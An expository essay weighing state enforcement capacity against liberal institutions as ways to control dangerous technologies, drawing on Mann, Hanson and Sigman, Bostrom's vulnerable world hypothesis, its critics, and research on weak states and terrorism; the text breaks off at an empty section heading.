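# Enforcement capacity and liberal institutions as controls on dangerous technologies

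## What are enforcement capacity and liberal institutions, and can a state have both?

Some technologies let a few people do very great harm. Nerve agents, enriched uranium and engineered pathogens are the established examples, and some researchers and governments now add advanced artificial intelligence. Proposals for controlling such technologies fall into two broad groups. One relies on states that can watch what people do and stop them. Its best-known recent form is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention would devastate civilisation unless states could police it closely. The other relies on institutions that restrain whoever holds power, including the state's own officials.

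Enforcement capacity is a state's ability to find out what people and firms in its territory do and to make them obey its rules. Liberal institutions are arrangements that limit, expose and correct those in power, such as courts, elected legislatures, a free press and individual rights. For example, a court can strike down an unlawful order, a newspaper can publish an inspection report that a ministry hid, and voters can remove a government. "Liberal" here does not refer to a political party or a view about taxes.

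There is a good argument that a state's strength is not a single quantity. If it were, more enforcement capacity would mean weaker liberal institutions, and vice versa, as people often imply.

### Two kinds of state power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor had nearly unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power. He could do as he liked with anyone his servants could seize, but they usually could not reach the person. A modern democracy has little despotic power, because its politicians answer to voters, financiers and the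 law, but it has extensive infrastructural power. It taxes income at source, keeps records on almost everyone and can enforce a decision nearly anywhere within the day.

Mann sorted states into four types by how much of each kind of power they had. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. Ancient empires such as Rome had high despotic power but limited infrastructural power, and capitalist democracies are the opposite. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to being high on both. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run as literacy, standard measures and fast communications spread, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend.

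Controlling a dangerous technology by licensing laboratories, tracing shipments or auditing companies takes infrastructural power. A Roman emperor could have had any alchemist killed, but he had no register of alchemists. The definition of infrastructural power allows the rulers who hold it to be subject to courts and elections. Mann even thought that despotism reduced a state's reach. He wrote that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did, though he made the point in a parenthesis and without figures.

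Infrastructural and despotic power are defined independently, but they may not be independent in practice. Mann expected a state with greater reach to make more binding rules, and so to be more likely to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even if it remained weak against powerful ones. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) goes further, arguing that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

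### The parts of capacity and how to measure them

Political scientists who measure state capacity have mostly kept Mann's concept of infrastructural power and left despotic power to the study of regimes. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) defines state capacity as the ability to perform a modern state's core functions: defending the country, keeping internal order, providing basic economic infrastructure and raising revenue. This is somewhat broader than enforcement capacity, so the paper's index is a proxy for it. The paper divides state capacity into three parts. Administrative capacity rests on competent officials, records, inspections and courts. Coercive capacity rests on police, armed forces and intelligence services. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise taxes.

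A state that can audit a firm's income already has much of what it needs to inspect the firm's laboratory. To tax incomes, it must know who its residents are and what they earn, employ collectors who do not steal the money, and pursue people who refuse to pay. Customs duties are much easier to collect, since an official can do it at the dock. Hanson and Sigman therefore treat a high share of income tax in a state's revenue as a sign of capacity and a high share of trade tax as a sign of weakness.

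Nobody can observe capacity directly. Hanson and Sigman treat it as a hidden quantity that leaves traces in 21 indicators, among them the frequency of censuses, military spending and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. For each indicator they assume

x = c + λy + ε

where x is the indicator's value for a country in a given year, y is the country's hidden capacity in that year, c is a constant, λ is the strength of the link between capacity and the indicator, and ε is error. A statistical procedure then works back from all the available indicators to the likely values of y. The result is 8,254 yearly scores covering 1960 to 2015. The scores also do reasonably well against evidence from outside the model. In an earlier experiment, economists had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see which postal services would send them back; at a given level of income, one more point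 of capacity went with about 21 percentage points more letters returned.

Hanson and Sigman also tried to score the three parts separately, but their models with two or three hidden quantities did not produce stable estimates. States that tax well also tend to administer well and keep order, so anyone who claims to have isolated the effect of one part has to show that it is not the effect of all three. Some researchers have tried, including Cullen Hendrix and Joseph Young, who separate military from bureaucratic capacity in their study of terrorism.

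In the index, the number of police officers per head has almost no correlation with overall capacity (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the number of soldiers has only a weak one (0.26). The quality of the bureaucracy correlates at 0.81. One explanation Hanson and Sigman offer is that rulers of weak or embattled states hire more police and soldiers because they are weak. The phrase "state security" causes a good deal of confusion because it can mean either a state's safety from threats or its security apparatus, which includes the police, the secret services and the troops who guard the government. A country with a large security apparatus may still have very little protection from threats.

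A standard measure of liberal institutions is the Liberal Democracy Index from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the institutions of electoral democracy, such as fair elections and free media, with civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the executive by the legislature and courts (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each indicator for a country, so that no single judgement decides a score. Because these ratings are informed opinions rather than counts, an expert who has just seen a government jail its opponents may also rate its courts lower, even if the courts have not changed.

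### Four combinations

States can have high or low capacity and strong or weak liberal limits, and all four combinations exist. The capacity ranks below come from the 2010 plot in Hanson and Sigman's appendix in *The State Capacity Dataset*, which ranks about 165 states; "high" means the upper half.

| | Strong liberal limits | Weak liberal limits |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Denmark: 1st for capacity in 2010; one of the three highest liberal scores in 2025 | Belarus: 44th for capacity in 2010; among the lowest liberal scores in 2025 |
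| **Low capacity** | Ghana: about 108th for capacity in 2010; liberal score above the world average at that time | Sudan: eighth from last for capacity in 2010; among the lowest liberal scores in 2025 |

The dates do not match because the capacity index stops in 2015. The gap matters little for Belarus and Sudan, because Alexander Lukashenko has ruled Belarus since 1994 and a general headed Sudan in both years. The World Bank's newer *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) would update the capacity data, but they rely on perceptions.

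Ghana's cell was the hardest to fill because few states combine weak administration with strong limits on their rulers. Ghana's limits are firmer than its neighbours' but weaker than Denmark's. The world average on the liberal index peaked at 0.41 in 2012, and Ghana stood clearly above it. Ghana's transfers of power are plainer evidence than the index, since the governing party lost the presidency and handed it over in 2001, 2009, 2017 and 2025.

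Like Belarus, China has one of the lowest liberal scores, but it ranked only 67th for capacity in 2010. That may surprise readers familiar with Chinese surveillance. A general index averages over many tasks, and a state can be far better at watching dissidents than at inspecting chemical plants. A state's capacity to control a particular technology may therefore be well above or below its national score.

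Countries' liberal limits seem to change more easily than their capacity. Most states with high capacity in 1975 still had it in 2015, though Venezuela and Kuwait both fell from the upper half in 1980 to the lower half by 2010. Countries can lose liberal limits much faster. According to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026), the United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries on the liberal index during 2025, and Nord and colleagues estimate that its legislature lost a third of its power to constrain the executive. These are expert ratings of very recent events, and later editions may revise them. A government that sets up files and agencies under strong limits would still have them if those limits were lost.

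### Why their effects are hard to separate

Most countries lie near the diagonal from Sudan, which is low on both enforcement capacity and liberal institutions, to Denmark, which is high on both. Hanson and Sigman report a correlation of 0.55 between their capacity index and Polity2, an older score that rates countries on a scale from autocracy to democracy. The index's correlation with the logarithm of income per head is 0.79. Rich countries tend to have both capable states and free institutions, so if Denmark has safer laboratories than Sudan, we cannot tell from the comparison whether wealth, state capacity or free institutions made them safer.

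The usual remedy is a regression that holds income constant, but it works only up to a point, because correlation between explanatory variables makes their separate effects harder to estimate. At a correlation of 0.79, a researcher needs 1/(1 − 0.79²), or about 2.7 times, as many countries to reach the precision that uncorrelated variables would allow, and the world does not have that many. The regressions in Hanson and Sigman, for example, predict infant mortality in 2010 from capacity in 1960, income in 1960, tax revenue and the average level of democracy in between. One more point of capacity goes with about 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 infants. Full democracy, compared with none, goes with about 9 fewer, but the standard error is above 7, so the true figure could be zero or twice as large.

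The measures also overlap. Three of the 21 capacity indicators are themselves V-Dem expert ratings, and one of these measures how far public officials respect the law. Another indicator, from a commercial risk-rating firm, scores the impartiality of the legal system. The liberal index also counts the rule of law, so the two indices are bound to correlate. The overlap does not make the measures useless, but a simple correlation across countries is not convincing evidence on its own. States that score high on one index and low on the other, and changes within a single country, are more informative.

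### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that state capacity and liberal limits belong together, because liberty survives only while the state and organised society are roughly equal in power. In their account, this balance leads both to grow. Citizens who can punish abuse will tolerate a state that taxes and regulates more, and a state that does more gives citizens more reason to organise and hold it to account. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes Acemoglu's summary of what happens without that balance. If society is too weak, the result is despotism, and if it is too strong, the state cannot protect its citizens. The essay contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but Switzerland built a capable federal state under those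 conditions, while Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people who want dangerous technologies controlled don't have to choose between enforcement and liberty, and in the long run they need both to keep the full benefit of either.

A serious objection is that capacity has often grown where society had little control over the state. Singapore's capacity rose steadily under one dominant party and ranked 22nd in the world in 2010. Uganda and Rwanda were among the five countries whose capacity rose most between 1975 and 2015, and for much of that time each had a ruler whom elections were unlikely to remove. This evidence suggests that the corridor is one of several ways to reach a capable state.

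The objection weakens a strong version of the thesis more than a modest one. Uganda and Rwanda started very low and had reached only the middle of the ranking by 2010, at 86th and 73rd. All 21 states that ranked above Singapore held competitive elections. A government without strong limits may therefore be able to build a fairly capable state but struggle to build a highly capable one. Or those 21 states may rank so high because they are rich and because the index rewards impartial officials. The data do not show which explanation is right, but they do show that a state can have high capacity with or without strong limits.

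### Three sources of danger

How much capacity or liberal limits can contribute also depends on who creates the danger. Private misuse is deliberate harm by people outside government, as when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A state's own programme is a second source, as when the Soviet Union secretly kept making biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them. The third is accident or negligence by a licensed operator, such as the company whose pesticide plant at Bhopal leaked gas in 1984 and killed thousands.

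A state needs enforcement capacity to stop private misuse, because it has to discover a plan that the people involved are hiding. That capacity offers no protection against a state's own programme, because the would-be enforcer is running it, so restraint has to come from a legislature, a court, a leak or another country. When the operator is licensed, the authorities already know the firm and its address. Control then depends on whether the inspector understands the plant and can safely offend its owner, and whether anyone listens to an engineer who reports a fault.

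Some cases fit more than one of these categories. An accident in a military laboratory belongs with state programmes, since the state would be inspecting itself. A company that trains an AI model carelessly is an operator, but a customer who uses the same model in an attack is a private misuser, and a measure that catches one may miss the other.

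## Do dangerous technologies call for stronger policing or for limits on state power?

The case for much stronger policing rests mainly on the risk of private misuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck.

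Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the weapon and, as far as anyone knows, no private group ever has. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have followed if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. If a government closed the physics departments, students would work out why, and if it confiscated glass and batteries, plenty of scraps would remain. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

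### From the urn to the police

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make grave crimes virtually impossible. No institution can reliably solve problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

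Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability and gives each an example.

| Example | What goes wrong | Who causes the harm | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | Mass destruction becomes cheap and simple | Individuals and small groups | Preventive policing |
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Whoever attacks first survives, so each side has a reason to attack | A few powerful states | Global governance |
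| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | Many slightly harmful acts add up to a disaster | Very large numbers of ordinary people | Rules that all states adopt and enforce |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | A technology carries a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into exotic matter | Researchers acting in good faith | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Bostrom's easy nukes are a case of private misuse, and his safe first strike is a danger that comes from states. A negligent chemical company does not fit his scheme well. His closest example to an industrial accident is the strangelets, but he has in mind dangers that careful people miss. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

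He arrives at policing by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping technological development would require halting nearly all inventive work worldwide, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy fails because other people will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials work for enriched uranium but not for common household materials, and punishment does not deter someone who is ready to die. That leaves preventive policing for easy nukes, which means watching people closely enough to stop a grave crime before they commit it. It leaves global governance for conflicts between states, which means an institution that can make every state comply.

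Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" to show how intensive the policing might have to be. Everyone must wear this device, which has cameras and microphones, round the neck. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he calculates, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its output. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of what else such a system could be used for.

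Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions of people, any state that failed to monitor its citizens, or to prevent misuse in some equally reliable way, would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that a state that refused to take such precautions because it valued personal freedom, or because its constitution protected privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if its institutions otherwise worked admirably. By that standard, even Denmark would become weakly governed if its courts struck down a law requiring such surveillance, because it would lack the legal power to enforce the rule despite having the means.

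### What the argument leaves open

Bostrom claims less than many of his critics suppose. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He thinks it gives a reason to support surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not say whether the reason outweighs the objections, which he hardly discusses. In the meantime, he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks on staff in some biological laboratories, better systems for whistleblowers, and stricter know-your-customer checks, which require suppliers to verify who their buyers are.

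He also doubts that domestic surveillance helps against dangers that come from states. The bloodiest wars depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations very effectively. He thinks that without a reliable way to settle disputes between states, stronger policing at home would just as plausibly worsen these dangers as ease them. This is a large concession because, as far as anyone knows, every nuclear weapon has belonged to a state.

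### How many attackers would get through?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out a city-destroying attack if it were easy, whatever the penalty. He offers no survey or crime statistics for the figure, but it allows a rough calculation. The expected number of attacks is

E = N × r × m × (1 − s)

where N is the population, r is the share of people willing to attack, m is the share of the willing who have the means, and s is the share of attempts that the police intercept. With 8.2 billion people, one in a million gives 8,200 willing attackers. If 1 per cent of them have the means, 82 remain. If the police intercept 99 per cent of those, the world can expect about 0.8 attacks.

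If each of 82 attempts independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸², or about 56 per cent. The police would have to stop 99.988 per cent of attempts to bring that down to 1 per cent. Every state tries to prevent murder, and none has come close to eliminating it. If 82 new attackers appeared each year, even a 1 per cent annual chance of at least one success would add up to 63 per cent over a century.

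The result depends heavily on unknown numbers, and the 1 per cent and 99 per cent figures are only illustrations. If one person in ten million were willing and one in a thousand of those had the means, the expected number of attacks would be about 0.8 without any policing. If everyone had the means, as in the story about glass and batteries, 99 per cent interception would leave 82 attacks.

Cutting the share of people with the means to attack from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the expected number of attacks tenfold, as does raising the interception rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Governments can often cut that share by licensing laboratories and suppliers, which intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring everyone. But licensing works only while an attack needs something scarce, such as enriched uranium or an unusual machine, and the argument for universal surveillance is about technologies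 that need nothing scarce.

Even a large cut in the number of attackers can leave much of the risk, because nobody knows how many successful attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so that the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Suppose that it lies between 1 and 8,200, distributed in this way, and that 8,200 people are willing and able to attack. Halving the number of attackers then cuts the chance of devastation by only about 8 per cent, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent. Stopping 99 per cent of them cuts it by about half. This supports his view that policing would have to be almost perfect against the worst technologies. A costly and intrusive system that fell somewhat short of that would add disappointingly little safety.

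The police also have to find the plotters among everyone else. A screen that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people would flag about 8.2 million innocents, or 1,000 for each of the 8,200 willing attackers. Counting only the 82 who could act, it would flag 100,000 innocents for each. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The screen would flag at least ten times as many innocents per plotter as the public might accept imprisoning even then. Investigators could check the people flagged before imprisoning anyone. If they could clear nine in ten of the innocents and none of the plotters, they would reach Bostrom's ratio for the 8,200 willing attackers, but they would still be holding about 820,000 innocent people.

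### Power and motive

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok replies that a government able to prevent a catastrophe may have no motive to do so. Modern states could tax carbon or charge drivers for using crowded roads, but few do. Many instead subsidise fossil fuels and water-hungry farming, because the people who gain are organised, while those who lose are scattered and barely notice. Tabarrok expects a world government to face the same pressures, with the cost of each favour spread over more taxpayers.

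The comparison with farm subsidies is weaker for mass murder, because a minister who tolerates a bad subsidy usually suffers nothing, but an attack on the capital could kill her. Rulers therefore have strong personal reasons to stop private attackers. They have much less reason to stop their own weapons programmes, which bring them power, and Tabarrok's argument is the more persuasive one on this point. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. He admits that none of his examples quite reaches 15 per cent of humanity, but no private group has killed on the scale of those examples.

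He goes further and predicts that a global surveillance state would look for black balls itself. It would need AI to interpret the recordings and powerful weapons to put down revolts, and it would have reason to hold back any invention that made new groups rich enough to challenge it. Bostrom mentions that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to break out. All this is speculation about an institution that has never existed, although the motives are ordinary.

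Several readers complained, with some justification, that the essay overstates Bostrom's position. Tabarrok writes as if even a slight belief in black balls would commit Bostrom to the continuous surveillance of everyone, and he treats the freedom tag as a plan. Bostrom was discussing a pathogen with which one person could kill billions when he remarked that not even one state could be allowed to opt out. The misreading is understandable, because Bostrom calls for worldwide surveillance in his paper's summary as a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction.

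Tabarrok and Bostrom are closer in practice than the essay's tone suggests. Tabarrok concedes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that a moderate increase in oversight of the riskiest technologies could do some good. Bostrom would start with similar measures, but the two disagree about whether to build anything stronger.

### One decision or many?

Tabarrok also argues that dispersed decisions hedge against error. If researchers, companies and donors each choose what to work on, others can make up for a bad choice, whereas a mistake by a state that chooses for everyone may last for decades, and nobody else may be free to work on the remedy. His example is laser enrichment, a cheaper way to enrich uranium for either reactors or bombs. A ban would bind companies such as General Electric and Hitachi but not North Korea, so it might hold back the peaceful use more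 than the military one. Bostrom says nobody should develop the same technology, because slightly cheaper electricity could hardly make up for easier bombs. Much depends on whether North Korea could master the method without the companies' work, which neither of them discusses.

Tabarrok adds that faster and broader invention can reduce danger. He assumes every dangerous technology has an antidote, as a virus may have a vaccine. If inventions are balls drawn from an urn, drawing several at a time improves the odds that the antidote arrives no later than the danger. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, the black ball comes first half the time if people draw one ball at a time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together with probability 9/99 and the black ball comes first about 45 per cent of the time, so broader research helps only a little in this model.

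But a remedy still has to be deployed after it is discovered. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while health services have to make, ship and inject billions of doses of vaccine. The argument avoids this objection if "antidote" means only a remedy cheap and quick enough to work as soon as someone discovers it, but then it is much harder to believe that every danger has one.

Whether dispersal is a good hedge depends on how many people have to get the decision right. Only one laboratory has to succeed for a vaccine to be found, so more laboratories are better. But a lethal recipe stays secret only if every laboratory that knows it decides not to publish. If 50 laboratories know the recipe and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. Bostrom and two colleagues had earlier named this problem the unilateralist's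 curse. Free enquiry is therefore much safer for finding remedies than for handling dangerous information, and some research produces both.

It would help to know in advance which research is dangerous. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping the space of possible technologies so that governments can identify the dangerous ones, or "black balls", before anyone invents them. He compares the map to a mechanic's knowledge of which parts of a car tend to fail. Tabarrok doubts that anyone can see far enough ahead. Nobody who worked on early quantum mechanics could have classed it as a weapon, yet it would count as a black ball if nuclear war killed billions. A good map would also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

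### Could a system of control become permanent?

People can usually vote out, overthrow or at least outlive a government that enforces a bad rule. Some liberals fear a system of control that would make all three impossible. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a lasting world dictatorship is itself a catastrophic risk. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 per cent probability that one will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more.

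Caplan's reasoning, which he had set out in an earlier Econlib post (2005), is that a totalitarian regime outlives its founders only if it finds heirs who still believe in it. To keep up with freer rivals, however, it has to let potential heirs learn about the outside world, and what they learn demoralises them. A world government would have no rivals and could keep its heirs ignorant. He concludes that people who turn to world government for protection against catastrophes could bring about a worse one. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffered under such a government could not move to another country.

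Bostrom accepts much of this, including that a world government run by people with a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He also accepts that even an unused surveillance system is dangerous because a later ruler could switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He still sees a case for building one in advance, because only hours or days might pass between a discovery and its misuse, which is too little time to build a reliable system. A careful system built in a calm period might also prevent a worse one from being built in panic after an attack. Its designers could make abuse harder, for instance by requiring several independent bodies to approve its use.

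Existing surveillance programmes give some reason to doubt those safeguards. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein as saying that even democracies with robust oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. Such failures are still far less severe than a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years. To last that long, a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and social change. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this as very difficult and ranks the problem somewhat below the organisation's top priorities.

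Caplan acknowledges that his 5 per cent figure, roughly one chance in 20,000 per year, involves guesswork. Even a perfect estimate would not settle the dispute, because a government deciding whether to build a surveillance system needs to know how much the system would raise the risk of tyranny and how much it would lower the risk of devastation. Neither Caplan nor Bostrom estimates these effects. Caplan's reasoning also applies much more strongly to a world government than to national policing, since a surveillance state with free neighbours still has rivals to keep up with, and some of its people can flee. His reasoning applies even less to licensing a few hundred laboratories.

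Defenders of global governance complain that critics count the harm governments do but forget the harm that comes from having no government. A speaker in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* suggests that the average person fared worse without a government in Somalia than under the worst excesses of Stalin. He gives no figures, and the comparison is hard to accept in the case of the peasants who starved in 1932 and 1933. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias makes the stronger point that war between states has been the main means of mass killing, and that a world government might be needed to end it. Caplan's argument does not answer this point. The institution most able to prevent a nuclear war may also be the most able to make a tyranny last.

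Repression might also produce more attackers. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. His central example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who has seen Red Guards beat her father to death invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is poor evidence for how common such people are, but the formula shows how large the effect would have to be. Raising interception from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the expected number of attacks tenfold, so the gain would disappear only if repression made ten times as many people willing to attack. If surveillance raised interception only from 90 to 92 per cent, a 25 per cent increase in willing attackers would cancel the gain.

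### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

The case for universal surveillance assumes that individuals and small groups can do more harm than they used to, or soon will. In his 2018 Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a trend in the damage done by small actors and found no strong one. Sandberg estimates that rifles and nuclear weapons have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and says the heavier weapons need large support teams.

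Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, one can imagine another that it would cause, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks Bostrom has looked harder for neglected benefits of stronger governance than for neglected harms. Bostrom's own remark that he says almost nothing about the downsides supports this criticism.

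A flat trend is weaker evidence against a black ball than it looks, because the hypothesis predicts a sudden jump. Tabarrok, who is not trying to support Bostrom's case, calculates how a long safe record could be compatible with a very dangerous future. Suppose that humanity has made a billion inventions without disaster. If each batch of 100,000 carried a 0.007 per cent risk, humanity would have had about an even chance of surviving this long. In two hundred years people might be making 3 billion inventions a year, and the same risk per batch would then leave a 12 per cent chance of surviving a single year. The calculation assumes that later inventions are no riskier than earlier ones, which he admits is doubtful.

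Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, agrees that new technologies are giving private actors unprecedented power to attack, but doubts that surveillance can solve the problem. The spread of that power is also undermining states' capacity to enforce the law, so giving up some liberty might not make people safer. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution is a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI that is more capable than people and works for their good. Controlling such a system is also an unsolved problem, which Torres recognises and urges researchers to prioritise.

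Bostrom, unlike Torres, thinks state power is growing, because cheaper cameras and better software are rapidly increasing what governments can observe in the physical world. He is less sure about the internet, where encryption helps people hide. He and Torres could both be right, about different countries. The same technologies might strengthen governments that already have capacity and overwhelm those that have little. That could push countries out of Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor on either side, towards despotism or towards state weakness. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) classifies Iran after 1979 as despotic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as weak.

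### What each side would have to show

Nobody can test the hypothesis directly without drawing a black ball, but much of the disagreement is about how states behave, which can be studied. People who favour stronger policing need to show that places with little enforcement capacity produce or shelter more of the danger. If attackers plan just as easily in well-policed countries, more police will not help much. Supporters also need evidence that security services stop attacks in time without accusing large numbers of innocent people. And since Bostrom concedes that domestic control may worsen the dangers from states, supporters should be able to show that governments with strong security services are no more likely to seek weapons of mass destruction or to lose control of them. If these governments are more likely to do so, surveillance could increase the total danger even while it reduced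 terrorism.

Nobody disputes that governments abuse power. Liberals also have to show that courts, elections and a free press help a state control hazards, or at least do not get in the way when it has to act quickly or keep a secret. If open societies discover dangers sooner but act on them later, half of the liberal case fails. The argument from permanent tyranny needs separate evidence about what happens to emergency powers after the emergency. If governments with strong limits usually give those powers up, a temporary increase in surveillance is much less frightening than Caplan suggests.

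## Do weak states export danger?

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States from Afghanistan in September 2001, many Western governments concluded that the world's weakest states endangered everyone else. President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy held that failing states now threatened America more than conquering ones did, and Britain, Canada and Australia took similar positions. In this debate, a weak state struggles to keep order, govern by law and provide basic services. A failed state has lost control of much of its territory or has stopped governing altogether. If such states do export danger, low enforcement capacity in one country threatens people in others, which makes the case for stronger policing much better.

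The belief that weak states export danger spread faster than the evidence for it. Stewart Patrick, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weak Links* (2011), complains that officials often argued from a single example, such as Afghanistan before 2001. Even that example is complicated. Al-Qaeda had its leaders and training camps in Afghanistan, but three of the four hijackers who flew the planes on September 11 had come together in Hamburg, and all four had taken flying lessons in the United States.

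### Failed states and terrorism

Terrorism has moved towards weaker states. Hendrix and Young (2014), in *State Capacity and Terrorism*, report that North America and Western Europe had 54 per cent of the world's attacks between 1970 and 1980 but about 10 per cent after the Cold War. In the later period, the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia together accounted for 54 per cent. These figures show where attacks happened, and a country can suffer many attacks without exporting any.

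In *Incubators of Terror*, Piazza (2008) tested directly whether weak states export terrorism by comparing 197 countries from 1973 to 2003. He used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts such as attacks per year, where many countries have none and a few have hundreds. Countries with chronic state failures were more likely to host groups that carried out transnational attacks, to have citizens who carried them out, and to be targets themselves. All three differences are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the differences may still be small.

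An attack counts as transnational if it involves people of more than one country, so a Somali group that kidnaps a foreign aid worker in Mogadishu has committed one without leaving Somalia. George (2018), in *State Failure and Transnational Terrorism*, separated attacks by where the attackers came from, using data for 1995 to 2013. Failed states suffered significantly more transnational attacks by their own nationals, but they neither attracted foreign terrorists nor produced terrorists who attacked other countries. Some of the attacks Piazza counted may therefore have been violence against foreigners inside failed states. However, the two studies cover different decades, and Hendrix and Young cite work by Brian Lai that found poorer states produced more attacks abroad between 1968 and 1998.

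Coggins (2015), in *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?*, offers another way to reconcile the findings. In her data on 153 countries from 1999 to 2008, most failing and failed states were not predisposed to terrorism. But among the most failed states, those at war or in political collapse were significantly more likely to suffer and to produce terrorism. A few extreme cases can make a whole category look dangerous. If 17 failed states have two attacks a year each and three have a hundred, the average is almost 17, though no state is close to that number. The period Coggins studied also includes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which may account for much of her result.

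More recent work has found a stronger link between weak states and terrorism. Just Security's *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States* describes two studies of more than 600 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2016. For every 1 per cent of its territory that a government lost, the groups based there lasted about 1.7 per cent longer. Groups in weak states also carried out more domestic attacks, transnational attacks and kidnappings. The result held whether the researchers measured weakness by income tax revenue, control of territory or a general index of fragility.

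These studies start from groups that already exist, so they cannot show that weak states produce more of them. A country might have very few groups that all last for decades. The studies also count an attack on a foreigner in the group's own country as transnational, so they do not contradict George. Still, Yemen shows that a weak state can be a base for attacks well beyond its borders. Since 2023 the Houthis, who control much of the country, have attacked ships in the Red Sea, which carries an estimated 12 per cent of world trade. United Nations investigators have traced many of their missiles and drones to Iran, so the Houthis did not rely on Yemeni technology alone.

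### Armies and administrators

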